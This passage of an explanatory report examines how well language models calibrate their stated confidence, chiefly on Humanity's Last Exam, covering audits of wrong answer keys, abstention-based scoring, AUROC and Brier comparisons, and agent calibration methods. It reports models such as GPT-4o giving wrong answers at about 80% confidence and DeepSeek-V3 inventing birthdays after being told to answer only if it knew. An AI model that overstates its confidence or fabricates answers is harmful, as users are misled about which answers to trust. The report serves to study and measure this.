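| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 54.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only on HLE) | 8.5% | 73% | 54.4% | 3.1% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34% | 54.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 53.8% | 2.5% |

The two error measures differ, but not by enough to explain a drop from 72% to 2.5%. A model's error on HLE does not carry over unchanged to other tests.

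The low LifeEval errors don't prove good judgement on their own, since a model that always stated 54% would have done just as well. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right is better evidence. It averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. But difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval. Guessing a lifespan to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20, whereas an HLE question may contain no sign that the obvious approach fails.

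Difficulty alone doesn't seem to account for GPT-4o's overconfidence on HLE. For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to question difficulty. GPT-4o's line implies it would be about 34 points overconfident on LifeEval questions with a 10% chance of success. On HLE, its average confidence was at least 77 points above its accuracy. The remaining overconfidence could come from the filter, from the lack of visible clues to difficulty, or from greater overconfidence on academic questions, but these results can't separate the three.

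Newer models are also overconfident. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, an image-based multiple-choice test that was not built from these models' failures. Accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, and all eight models were overconfident on average. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 59.6 points for the worst model. On MMLU-Pro, a text test, higher-confidence answers were generally more accurate, but several models were still strongly overconfident.

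### The same effect in people

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977.

The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour, is statistical. A harder question lowers the chance of a right answer, but lowers confidence only as far as the person notices the difficulty. For example, someone who notices half of the difficulty would state a confidence halfway between the true chance and 60%.

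| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 15 points too low |
| 60% | 60% | none |
| 10% | 35% | 25 points too high |

Someone whose average confidence equals their accuracy on a suitable mix of questions would look badly overconfident on a test of only the hardest ones, even though their way of judging themselves has not changed. HLE's filter makes this effect stronger because it selects questions by the models' actual mistakes as well as by general difficulty.

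Other psychologists explain human overconfidence by motives, such as the wish to think well of oneself. The effect in models suggests that overconfidence doesn't require such a motive. This is weak evidence about people, though, because models learn from human writing and may copy how people state confidence. Like people, models prefer round numbers, and the non-reasoning models chose a multiple of 5% for 91.4% of their confidence estimates on LifeEval.

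People may nevertheless be better than models at knowing when to answer. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live quiz matches with 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct. Each of the 243 questions was a series of clues that became easier. A team could interrupt at any point with an answer, so it had to judge when it knew enough.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, and all the models were most overconfident early in each question, when the clues were hardest. Most human teams were less accurate than the best models for much of each question, but still had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions. In a separate survey of 15 players, people were usually more than 50% likely to interrupt when they had the right answer, while the models stayed below 45%. Lowering the models'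 confidence uniformly would have prevented some wrong interruptions but made the models withhold even more right answers.

However, *GRACE* also has a selection problem. The question writers could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, as they worked, and had to write questions that it could not answer correctly before the second-to-last sentence. Sung and colleagues encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses from GPT-3.5, and wanted its confidence in right guesses to stay low. They then found the same two faults in newer models. Editors also made sure that the clues were clear to people, so the comparison favoured the human players.

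*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with ChatGPT by asking both to estimate how many questions they would get right, and to estimate again afterwards.

| | Actual average score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |

People and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores, but ChatGPT did so by much more. After answering the questions, people brought their average estimate closer to their real score, while ChatGPT's moved slightly further away.

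The best recent models may have caught up with people. *ConfidenceBench* included one human tester, who got 70.5% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105. The best model on that measure, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but had a worse Brier score. One tester is weak evidence about people in general, especially as Sung and colleagues found large differences in calibration even among experienced quiz players.

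## How wrong answer keys distort the measurement

One HLE question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a smaller model draft the next few words. The large model then accepts or rejects each one. The question asks what share of the drafted words a model should accept on average if it does both jobs. The original answer key had "less than 1", because graphics chips run the two steps differently and get slightly different numbers. *HLE-Verified*, a project to check and repair the exam, changed the answer to exactly 1, because the rule for accepting a word compares the two models' probabilities for it, and here they are the same.

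Suppose a model answers "exactly 1" with 95% confidence. HLE counts this as a confident mistake under the original key, though the answer is correct under the corrected key. The model couldn't have avoided the penalty by judging its own knowledge more accurately, because it has no access to the key.

Wrong answer keys distort the measured calibration of a well-calibrated model more as its ability grows. The table below shows this for a hypothetical model on an exam where 15% of the keys are wrong. The model has the same chance of being right on every question and states that chance as its confidence. The figures assume that the model is equally likely to know the correct answer whether or not the key is wrong, and that its answer never matches a wrong key.

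| True accuracy and stated confidence | Recorded accuracy | Calibration error, before noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 15.0% |

If 15% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would score 85% and appear overconfident by 15 percentage points. To get a calibration error of zero, it would have to state 85% confidence in its answers, even though all of them were correct.

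Wrong answer keys can also make a model look better, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key is marked correct. This is most likely on multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers to choose from, or when the model has learned the public answers in training.

Wrong answer keys can't explain the very high calibration errors at launch. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an average confidence above 80%. Even if 15% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all those questions correctly, its true accuracy would have been only about 18%.

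### Why the audits disagree

HLE's reviewers were likely to miss wrong answer keys because they had a five-minute limit on checking. In the first round, Phan and colleagues asked them to check only that an answer was plausible.

The difficulty test probably raised the share of questions with wrong keys, because a model that answered such a question correctly counted as having failed it. If only 5% of the 70,000 submission attempts had a wrong key, and no model ever matched one, all 3,500 would have passed the test and made up 27% of the 13,000 attempts that reached human reviewers.

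In July 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a slightly lower figure and describes those answers as "incorrect or misleading", a looser standard than contradiction by the literature.

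The exam's makers ran two audits of their own before release, each on 200 questions. Experts from leading American research universities reviewed the questions, and the question writers could reply to any objection. After the first audit, the makers looked for types of question that often caused trouble, such as open-ended questions or those whose answers relied on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. The second audit, on a new sample, gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

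In response to FutureHouse, they also ran a separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | About 30% |
| Makers | All subjects | Experts still disagree after the writer's reply | 15.4% |
| Makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after full review | About 18% |
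| Makers | Biology, chemistry and health | A single reviewer objects | 25% |

The last two rows come from the same review, so the standard of proof alone accounts for the seven-point difference between them. Phan and colleagues argue that the stricter standard is right because a single reviewer can miss evidence that supports an answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, which the others had overlooked.

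They give two further reasons why an outside audit might overcount errors. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and a reviewer looking for a perfect answer may reject every option.

These are fair points about whether a key is wrong, but they are less reassuring about calibration. If an answer rests on an unpublished experiment that contradicts the published papers, a model that follows the papers is being reasonable, but HLE still records a confident mistake. The right of reply also gave a say to writers with prize money or co-authorship at stake. On the other hand, FutureHouse's method treats published research as the final authority, and published research is sometimes wrong.

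Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong either. When specialists split over an answer, 95% confidence is probably too high whichever side is right, so some of the calibration penalty reflects real overconfidence.

The dispute matters less for the exam as a whole than the headline figures suggest. Thirty percent of 321 questions is about 96, or just under 4% of the exam. If the true rate in these subjects is 18%, about 40 fewer questions are affected.

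### How HLE-Verified checked the questions

Researchers at Alibaba, including members of the team that builds its Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* in February 2026. They tried to check every question and repair the faulty ones.

Outside specialists first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models then attempted each question, with eight samples to allow for variation, and the researchers compared the results with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They kept a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think both the question and the answer were sound, and 668 of the 2,500 questions passed.

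Two outside teams independently corrected the questions that seemed repairable. Each team corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. Models generated further candidate repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose one version or combined several, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers set aside the remaining 689 as uncertain, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

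"Uncertain" means that the checkers couldn't decide whether an answer was right, not that it was probably wrong. Among the questions that failed the first stage, they marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. They could usually decide in mathematics and biology, where they found 37% and 38% of the answers wrong. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, because the researchers could check corrections more reliably in those fields.

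A question marked "revised" did not necessarily have a wrong key, because many repairs changed only the worked solution, which HLE's scoring never uses. GPT-5.2's published accuracy rose by 38.0 points on text questions with repairs to the question or answer, and by 9.95 points across all text questions. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired group makes up about 26% of all text questions. The same calculation gives 26%, to the nearest point, for four of the other six models.

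The 26% is roughly 560 of the 2,150 or so text questions, and it includes questions whose wording changed but whose answer didn't. In computer science, for example, 95% of the faults in the questions themselves were problems with notation or formatting. The share of keys that the project found to be wrong is therefore below 26%, although the uncertain group may contain more wrong keys.

Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. In one medical question, a patient has complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer located the damage in the reticular formation, and the corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. In a geometry question, the original formula failed on small cases that the researchers worked out. The speculative decoding correction is more debatable, since an engineer who ran the experiment on real chips might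 well see slightly less than 1.

### How much the error fell

The Alibaba researchers ran each model five times on each question and calculated the calibration error with HLE's official code. The table shows results before and after the repairs. "Repaired" refers to text questions where the question or the answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, repaired | Error, repaired | Accuracy, all text | Error, all text |
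|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% | 25% → 36% | 56% → 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% | 30% → 39% | 55% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% |
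| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% → 48% | 79% → 44% | 30% → 38% | 66% → 57% |

A few of these numbers may be slightly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's accuracies before the repairs match to two decimal places on both sets, which looks like a copying mistake. Some of the gains in the paper's text also differ from those in its table, mostly by less than a point.

Higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the fall in calibration error. On the repaired questions, accuracy rose by 34.4 points on average and the error fell by 34.3. Across all text questions, accuracy rose by 9.0 points and the error fell by 8.9. Average confidence across the full set barely changed, so each additional right answer narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

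The improvement still matters. Because the models stayed the same and only the exam changed, the fall in error is an estimate of how much of the original error the exam caused. For these seven models, it was 7 to 10 points, or between an eighth and a fifth of the total.

Most of the overconfidence therefore remains after the corrections. Calibration errors across all text questions still ranged from 32% to 63%. Gemini 3 Pro's error of 49% was only about three points lower than if the model had stated 100% confidence every time. More wrong keys may remain among the uncertain questions, but there would have to be very many of them to explain errors that large.

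The distortion also didn't grow with accuracy as it does in the hypothetical example. Error fell by 10 points for Grok 4.1, which had the lowest original accuracy of the seven models, and by 7 points for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate. The example assumes that questions with wrong keys are as hard as the rest, which seems untrue.

On questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repairs, depending on the model. The models apparently noticed some of the missing conditions and contradictions. *HLE-Verified* suggests using low confidence to find faulty questions. This might work for bad wording, but it helps much less when a clear question has a wrong key. In that case, high confidence in an answer that contradicts the key might be the better warning.

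### Whether models influenced the corrections

If the repaired keys are biased towards the answers models tend to give, the gains are partly circular. A model could confidently give the same wrong answer as an earlier model and be marked correct because the new key contains that answer.

Questions that strong models consistently got "wrong" could trigger another expert check, but a question was less likely to be noticed if the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. In the repair stage, one prompt contained the question, the existing answer and earlier model responses, with an instruction to give the correct answer. Another described the model as "the final adjudicator" and instructed it to choose among candidate repairs or reject them all.

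*HLE-Verified* describes all of this as supporting evidence, with human experts making the final decisions, and its rules state that agreement among models is not proof. But the paper doesn't identify the models used for checking or report how many corrected answers began as a model's suggestion. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, shows no sign of special treatment, since its 34-point gain on the repaired questions is about average.

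The accuracies contain one suggestive pattern. Taking the repaired group as 26% of the text questions gives each model's approximate accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Repaired questions, after correction | Other text questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 43% | 24% |

Grok 4.1 did almost as well as the best models on the repaired questions, but only half as well as Gemini 3 Pro on the others. One would expect this if the corrected keys followed the models' common answers, but also if the corrections were all sound, because a fairly easy question could get into HLE if its key was wrong. Any wrong keys among the uncertain questions complicate the comparison further by lowering the scores in the last column.

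A direct test would be to give a sample of the repaired questions to experts who had seen neither the old key nor any model's answer. If they usually reached the same answers as the new key, the worry about circularity would largely disappear.

### The makers' own corrections

The organisers first tried to correct the exam through a bug bounty, which ended in March 2025 and covered wrong answers and serious errors in the questions. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's writer where they thought it appropriate. They also recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, which the original reviewers had not had to do. When a student found an error, the organisers, the writer and the auditors discussed it until they agreed.

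FutureHouse published its audit four months after the bounty closed, so many doubtful answers had evidently survived it. Phan and colleagues then promised HLE-Rolling, which would be corrected regularly. Scale Labs says the release of 17 September 2026 resulted from a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts.

That release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so its effect on calibration is hard to interpret. Correcting a key usually raises a capable model's accuracy and lowers its calibration error, while replacing an easy question with a hard one usually does the opposite. The two changes could cancel out, leaving a model with the same calibration error on the original and on HLE-Rolling. To measure the effect of the corrections alone, evaluators would have to compare results on the questions that appear in both versions.

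HLE-Diamond keeps only 1,000 questions. A smaller set is easier to check thoroughly, but how the questions are selected affects measured calibration. If experts doubt a question's key, dropping the question removes an unfair penalty. But dropping questions because strong models disagree with the key would also remove some of those models' real mistakes, making them look better calibrated than they are.

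High scores put a rough limit on how many wrong keys a set can contain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, so its answers conflict with about 20% of the keys, and no more than about 20% of the keys can be wrong unless the model sometimes matched a wrong one. The best published score on the original exam is 61.4%, so up to 39% of its keys could be wrong under the same assumption.

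## What the calibration error leaves out

Even if HLE's answer key had no errors, the calibration error would be a poor guide to how often a model makes things up or which of its answers a user should believe. In one experiment, a method nearly eliminated the calibration error on HLE questions but hardly improved how well confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Confident mistakes and hallucinations

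Phan and colleagues first took the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, a claim that the *Nature* article drops. A model that invents every answer can still have a calibration error of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe both this case and the opposite one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that answers every question correctly but always states 0% confidence has an error of 100% without making anything up.

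The launch results nevertheless support the makers' interpretation better than these cases suggest. GPT-4o did give a great many wrong answers with high confidence. Its average confidence was above 80%, and it got so few questions right that its confidence in its wrong answers must also have averaged about 80%. Excessive caution can't explain its calibration error of 89%, because if it had stated 0% every time, the error would have been only about 3%.

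A high calibration error becomes weaker evidence of overconfidence as accuracy rises. A model that gets half of the questions right has a calibration error of about 50% whether it always states 100% confidence or always states 0%. On HLE, the first model would give 1,250 wrong answers with complete confidence, and the second would give none. Current models are very unlikely to state such low confidence, but an error of about 50% is now typical and no longer proves overconfidence by itself. Publishing average confidence next to it, as Han and colleagues did for four OpenAI models, would show whether a model is overconfident.

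Definitions of hallucination also differ. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, and their examples include miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". By that definition, nearly every wrong answer on HLE is a hallucination whatever the stated confidence, and accuracy is enough to estimate how many there are. Elsewhere they describe hallucinating as guessing "instead of admitting uncertainty". By that description, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence may not be a hallucination, because the model has expressed as much uncertainty as HLE's format allows.

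Kalai and colleagues reply that it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers, especially from users who ignore warnings about them. This is a good argument about chatbots but a weaker objection to HLE's measure, because an exam that requires an answer can still test whether the model reports low confidence when it guesses.

### When calibration leads to false statements

Calibration in a different sense can make some false statements unavoidable. Before developers train a chatbot to follow instructions, they train a base model to predict text. Kalai and colleagues treat a base model as calibrated if the text it generates exceeds a certain probability under the model as often as real text does. They show that standard training tends to produce this kind of calibration, because if the two rates differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

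They then turn the text generator into a true-or-false classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives that statement a high enough probability, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors. The classifier's mistakes set a minimum for the generator's:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

Here δ is the model's miscalibration. A question about a person's birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is only about 0.005. If the training data contain no pattern that separates true birthdays from false ones, the misclassification rate will be high, and a calibrated base model will generate many false birthdays.

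For facts without a pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for a base model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text and so miscalibrated in this sense.

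The theorem concerns the probabilities of text, so it doesn't predict the percentages that chatbots state on HLE. But it shows why being well calibrated is different from not making things up. Further training can remove many false statements but can also damage calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred responses.

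### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A model cannot raise its accuracy score on HLE by declining to answer (abstaining). Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

This affects much more than HLE. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may score an unhelpful response below a fair one that contains made-up facts. Models also guess outside such tests. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

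They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. The paper lists a penalty of two points for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives three.

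The effect on an overconfident model is severe. The invented model from the start of this report gave 40 answers at 95% confidence (10 right), 40 at 60% (8 right) and 20 at 20% (4 right). Suppose it answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 78 | 0 | 22 |
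| 50% | 1 | 18 | 62 | 20 | −44 |
| 75% | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | −80 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 30 | 60 | −260 |

A program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than this model at every threshold except zero. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while developers compete on accuracy. HLE already asks models to state a confidence with each answer, so anyone with a model's individual responses could calculate a table like this without running the model again. The results would be approximate, since a model told about the penalties might answer differently.

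Some existing tests do reward abstention. The Bias Benchmark for QA includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. AbstentionBench covers many kinds of unanswerable question. *ConfidenceBench* cites AbstentionBench's finding that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining.

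These tests measure a slightly different ability from the one HLE would require. Their questions can't be answered from the information given, and a model can sometimes detect this from the wording. Every HLE question is supposed to have an answer, so a model would have to detect that it can't answer correctly.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A user needs this to decide which answers to believe. Suppose three models give the same ten answers, five right and five wrong, but state different confidences.

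| Answers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| One wrong | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| One right | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Four wrong | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| **RMS calibration error** | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| **Brier score** | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.425 |
| **AUROC** | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated if each group contains only answers with the same confidence. But a user of model B can keep the five answers at 80%, four of which are correct, while a user of model A has no basis for choosing which answers to keep.

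AUROC measures this difference. It compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, for 25 pairs in total. A pair scores one point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied, and AUROC is the total score divided by the number of pairs. For model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, equal confidence in eight and lower confidence in one, so its AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. For model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50.

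Model C has the same AUROC as model B because it ranks the answers in the same order. Model C is badly overconfident, but someone who noticed that its answers at 100% confidence were usually right and those at 90% were usually wrong could use it just as well as model B. AUROC doesn't measure whether the confidence levels are too high or too low, so it can't replace the calibration error.

The Brier score takes both into account. Model B's four right answers at 80% each miss by 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared, and so do its four wrong answers at 20%. Each of the other two misses by 0.8, which gives 0.64. The average over the ten answers is 0.16. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

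Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the groups

The calibration part is zero for models A and B. The other part is smaller for model B because it has sorted its answers into a mostly right group and a mostly wrong one.

The Brier score's weakness is that it also depends on overall accuracy. A model that states its exact accuracy every time scores 0.25 if it gets half of its answers right, but only 0.09 if it gets a tenth right. A model can therefore easily get a low Brier score on a test where it gets nearly every answer wrong.

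### A near-perfect calibration error on HLE

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested agents, which are models that work in several steps and can use tools, in this case web search and Python code. On 500 HLE questions, the agent's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.656. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), reduced it to 0.031.

HTC is a separate program that examines the probabilities the model computed for each token as the agent worked. It does not change the agent or ask it for a better estimate. It reduces the probabilities to 48 numbers: 19 describe how the probabilities change from step to step, 10 how steady they are within a step, 14 what happens in the first and last steps, and 5 how long the work is. HTC multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of success.

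The researchers set the weights using questions where they already knew whether the agent had succeeded, then tested the program on other questions from the same benchmark. The best version drops features that add little, and for HLE it kept only about eight of the 48. A simple formula suits this task because running agents is expensive, which limits the data to a few hundred examples that a larger model could easily overfit.

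The last row of this table is a calculation for comparison. The others are the paper's results on HLE.

| Source of confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| HTC, trained on HLE | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| HTC, trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.349 | 0.645 |
| 10% for every answer | about 0 | about 0.090 | 0.500 |

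The calibration error fell by 95%, but AUROC rose by only 0.03.

Most of the improvement seems to come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The other scores in the paper imply an accuracy of about 10%. One of the simpler methods, which averages token probabilities and then adjusts them, has a calibration error of 0.433 and a Brier score of 0.277. If its confidence hardly varied, the squared calibration error accounts for 0.187 of that Brier score. The remaining 0.090 is what an accuracy of 10% would produce (0.1 × 0.9). Someone who knew the success rate could match HTC's Brier score by assigning 10% confidence to every answer.

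Results from the version trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, support this explanation. On HLE questions it ranked answers just as well as the version trained on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its calibration error was 0.504. Training on HLE improved the overall level of the estimates but not their ranking. Conversely, when Zhang, Xiong and Wu applied the version trained on HLE to MATH500, a set of competition problems, its calibration error was 0.75, almost certainly because it still gave low chances of success on problems the agent usually solved.

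The small rise in AUROC may not be real. Two of the simpler methods include temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences by the same rule and so can't change their order. AUROC should have stayed the same, but it rose from 0.604 to 0.628 for one method and from 0.551 to 0.570 for the other, probably because the researchers fitted the adjustment separately to different parts of the data. Whatever the cause, changes of about 0.02 can arise without any better ranking. The sample also had only about 50 right answers, which makes any AUROC imprecise.

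Grading mistakes could also hide some discrimination. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. When only about one answer in ten is right, a few wrong verdicts can make up a large share of the answers marked correct, which tends to pull AUROC towards 0.5.

HTC improved discrimination much more on other tests, raising AUROC from 0.655 to 0.752 on SimpleQA and from 0.593 to 0.706 on GPQA. The token probabilities evidently contain useful information about some mistakes. Later researchers have used HTC as a baseline, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) calls it a stronger one than average token probability. That paper excludes the step in which an agent submits its finished solution, because the probabilities there mainly reflect the end of the procedure.

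HTC's low calibration error is still useful. An agent that reports 76% confidence but succeeds only 10% of the time could mislead its user badly, and reporting 10% would prevent that. But that 10% figure wouldn't help the user much in finding the 50 right answers among the 500.

### Accuracy and calibration on ConfidenceBench

A test can avoid some of these problems by using the Brier score as its main measure. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating the actual probability that its answer is correct. HLE's calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can score just as well by stating its average accuracy on every question.

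*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) applied the Brier score to 15 models and 200 private multiple-choice questions. Its four categories test different kinds of uncertainty:

- Spatial reasoning: where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Precise calculation: multiplying a digit of one square root by another square root.
- Exact recall: the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
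- Unknowable facts: the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Unlike HLE's prompt, the instructions define the confidence scale, with 100 meaning certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. The scoring is also less harsh on refusals, counting each as a random answer at 25% confidence, while HLE would count it as a wrong answer at 100%. Most refusals came from the recall questions, because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

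The table shows six of the 15 models. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 6.7% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
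| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as better calibrated than the more accurate Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and repeated runs differed much more than the two models did. GPT-5 had a lower expected calibration error than Opus 4.6, but that difference was also too small to matter.

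Opus looks better in the last column. Its Brier score was 44% lower than constant confidence would have given, compared with 28% lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini matched Opus partly by getting more questions right, while Opus's stated confidence was more informative about which answers were right. The distribution of Opus's answers supports this, since they spanned the whole range of confidence and were right more often at higher levels.

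Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide clearer evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Their accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, but Gemini's calibration error was about twice as high. Gemini's Brier score was also no better than it would have been with the same confidence on every question, so a user would have learned as much from knowing that it gets 69% of such questions right as from reading the confidence it stated for each answer.

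Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing blindly and stating 25% confidence every time. Most people would still prefer answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, to blind guesses. The blind guesser does well on the Brier score because it is usually wrong and states a correspondingly low confidence.

On the unknowable questions, models often stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. Even a model that recognises a question as unanswerable can therefore be underconfident. HLE's calibration error would treat this as the same kind of fault as overconfidence, although it is much less dangerous to users.

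*ConfidenceBench* is too narrow to rank models in general, because it has only 200 questions, all by one writer. Its low calibration errors are consistent with the high ones on HLE, because its questions were easier for the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of them correctly, compared with 46% of the questions on HLE.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models don't report useful confidence by themselves, developers can try training them to do so. Yax and colleagues did this with ten small open models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to predict its chance of success before answering. To test the models on unfamiliar topics, the researchers put each subject, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, entirely in either the training set or the test set.

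Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the trained ones gave their prediction through an added component that reads the model's internal activity. Still, the improvement appeared in every model and on every dataset.

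Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to predict. One possibility was accuracy, defined as the probability the model gives to the correct option. Another was output consistency, their term for how strongly the model favours any one option. Output consistency is 0 when the model gives all options the same probability and 1 when it gives all the probability to one option.

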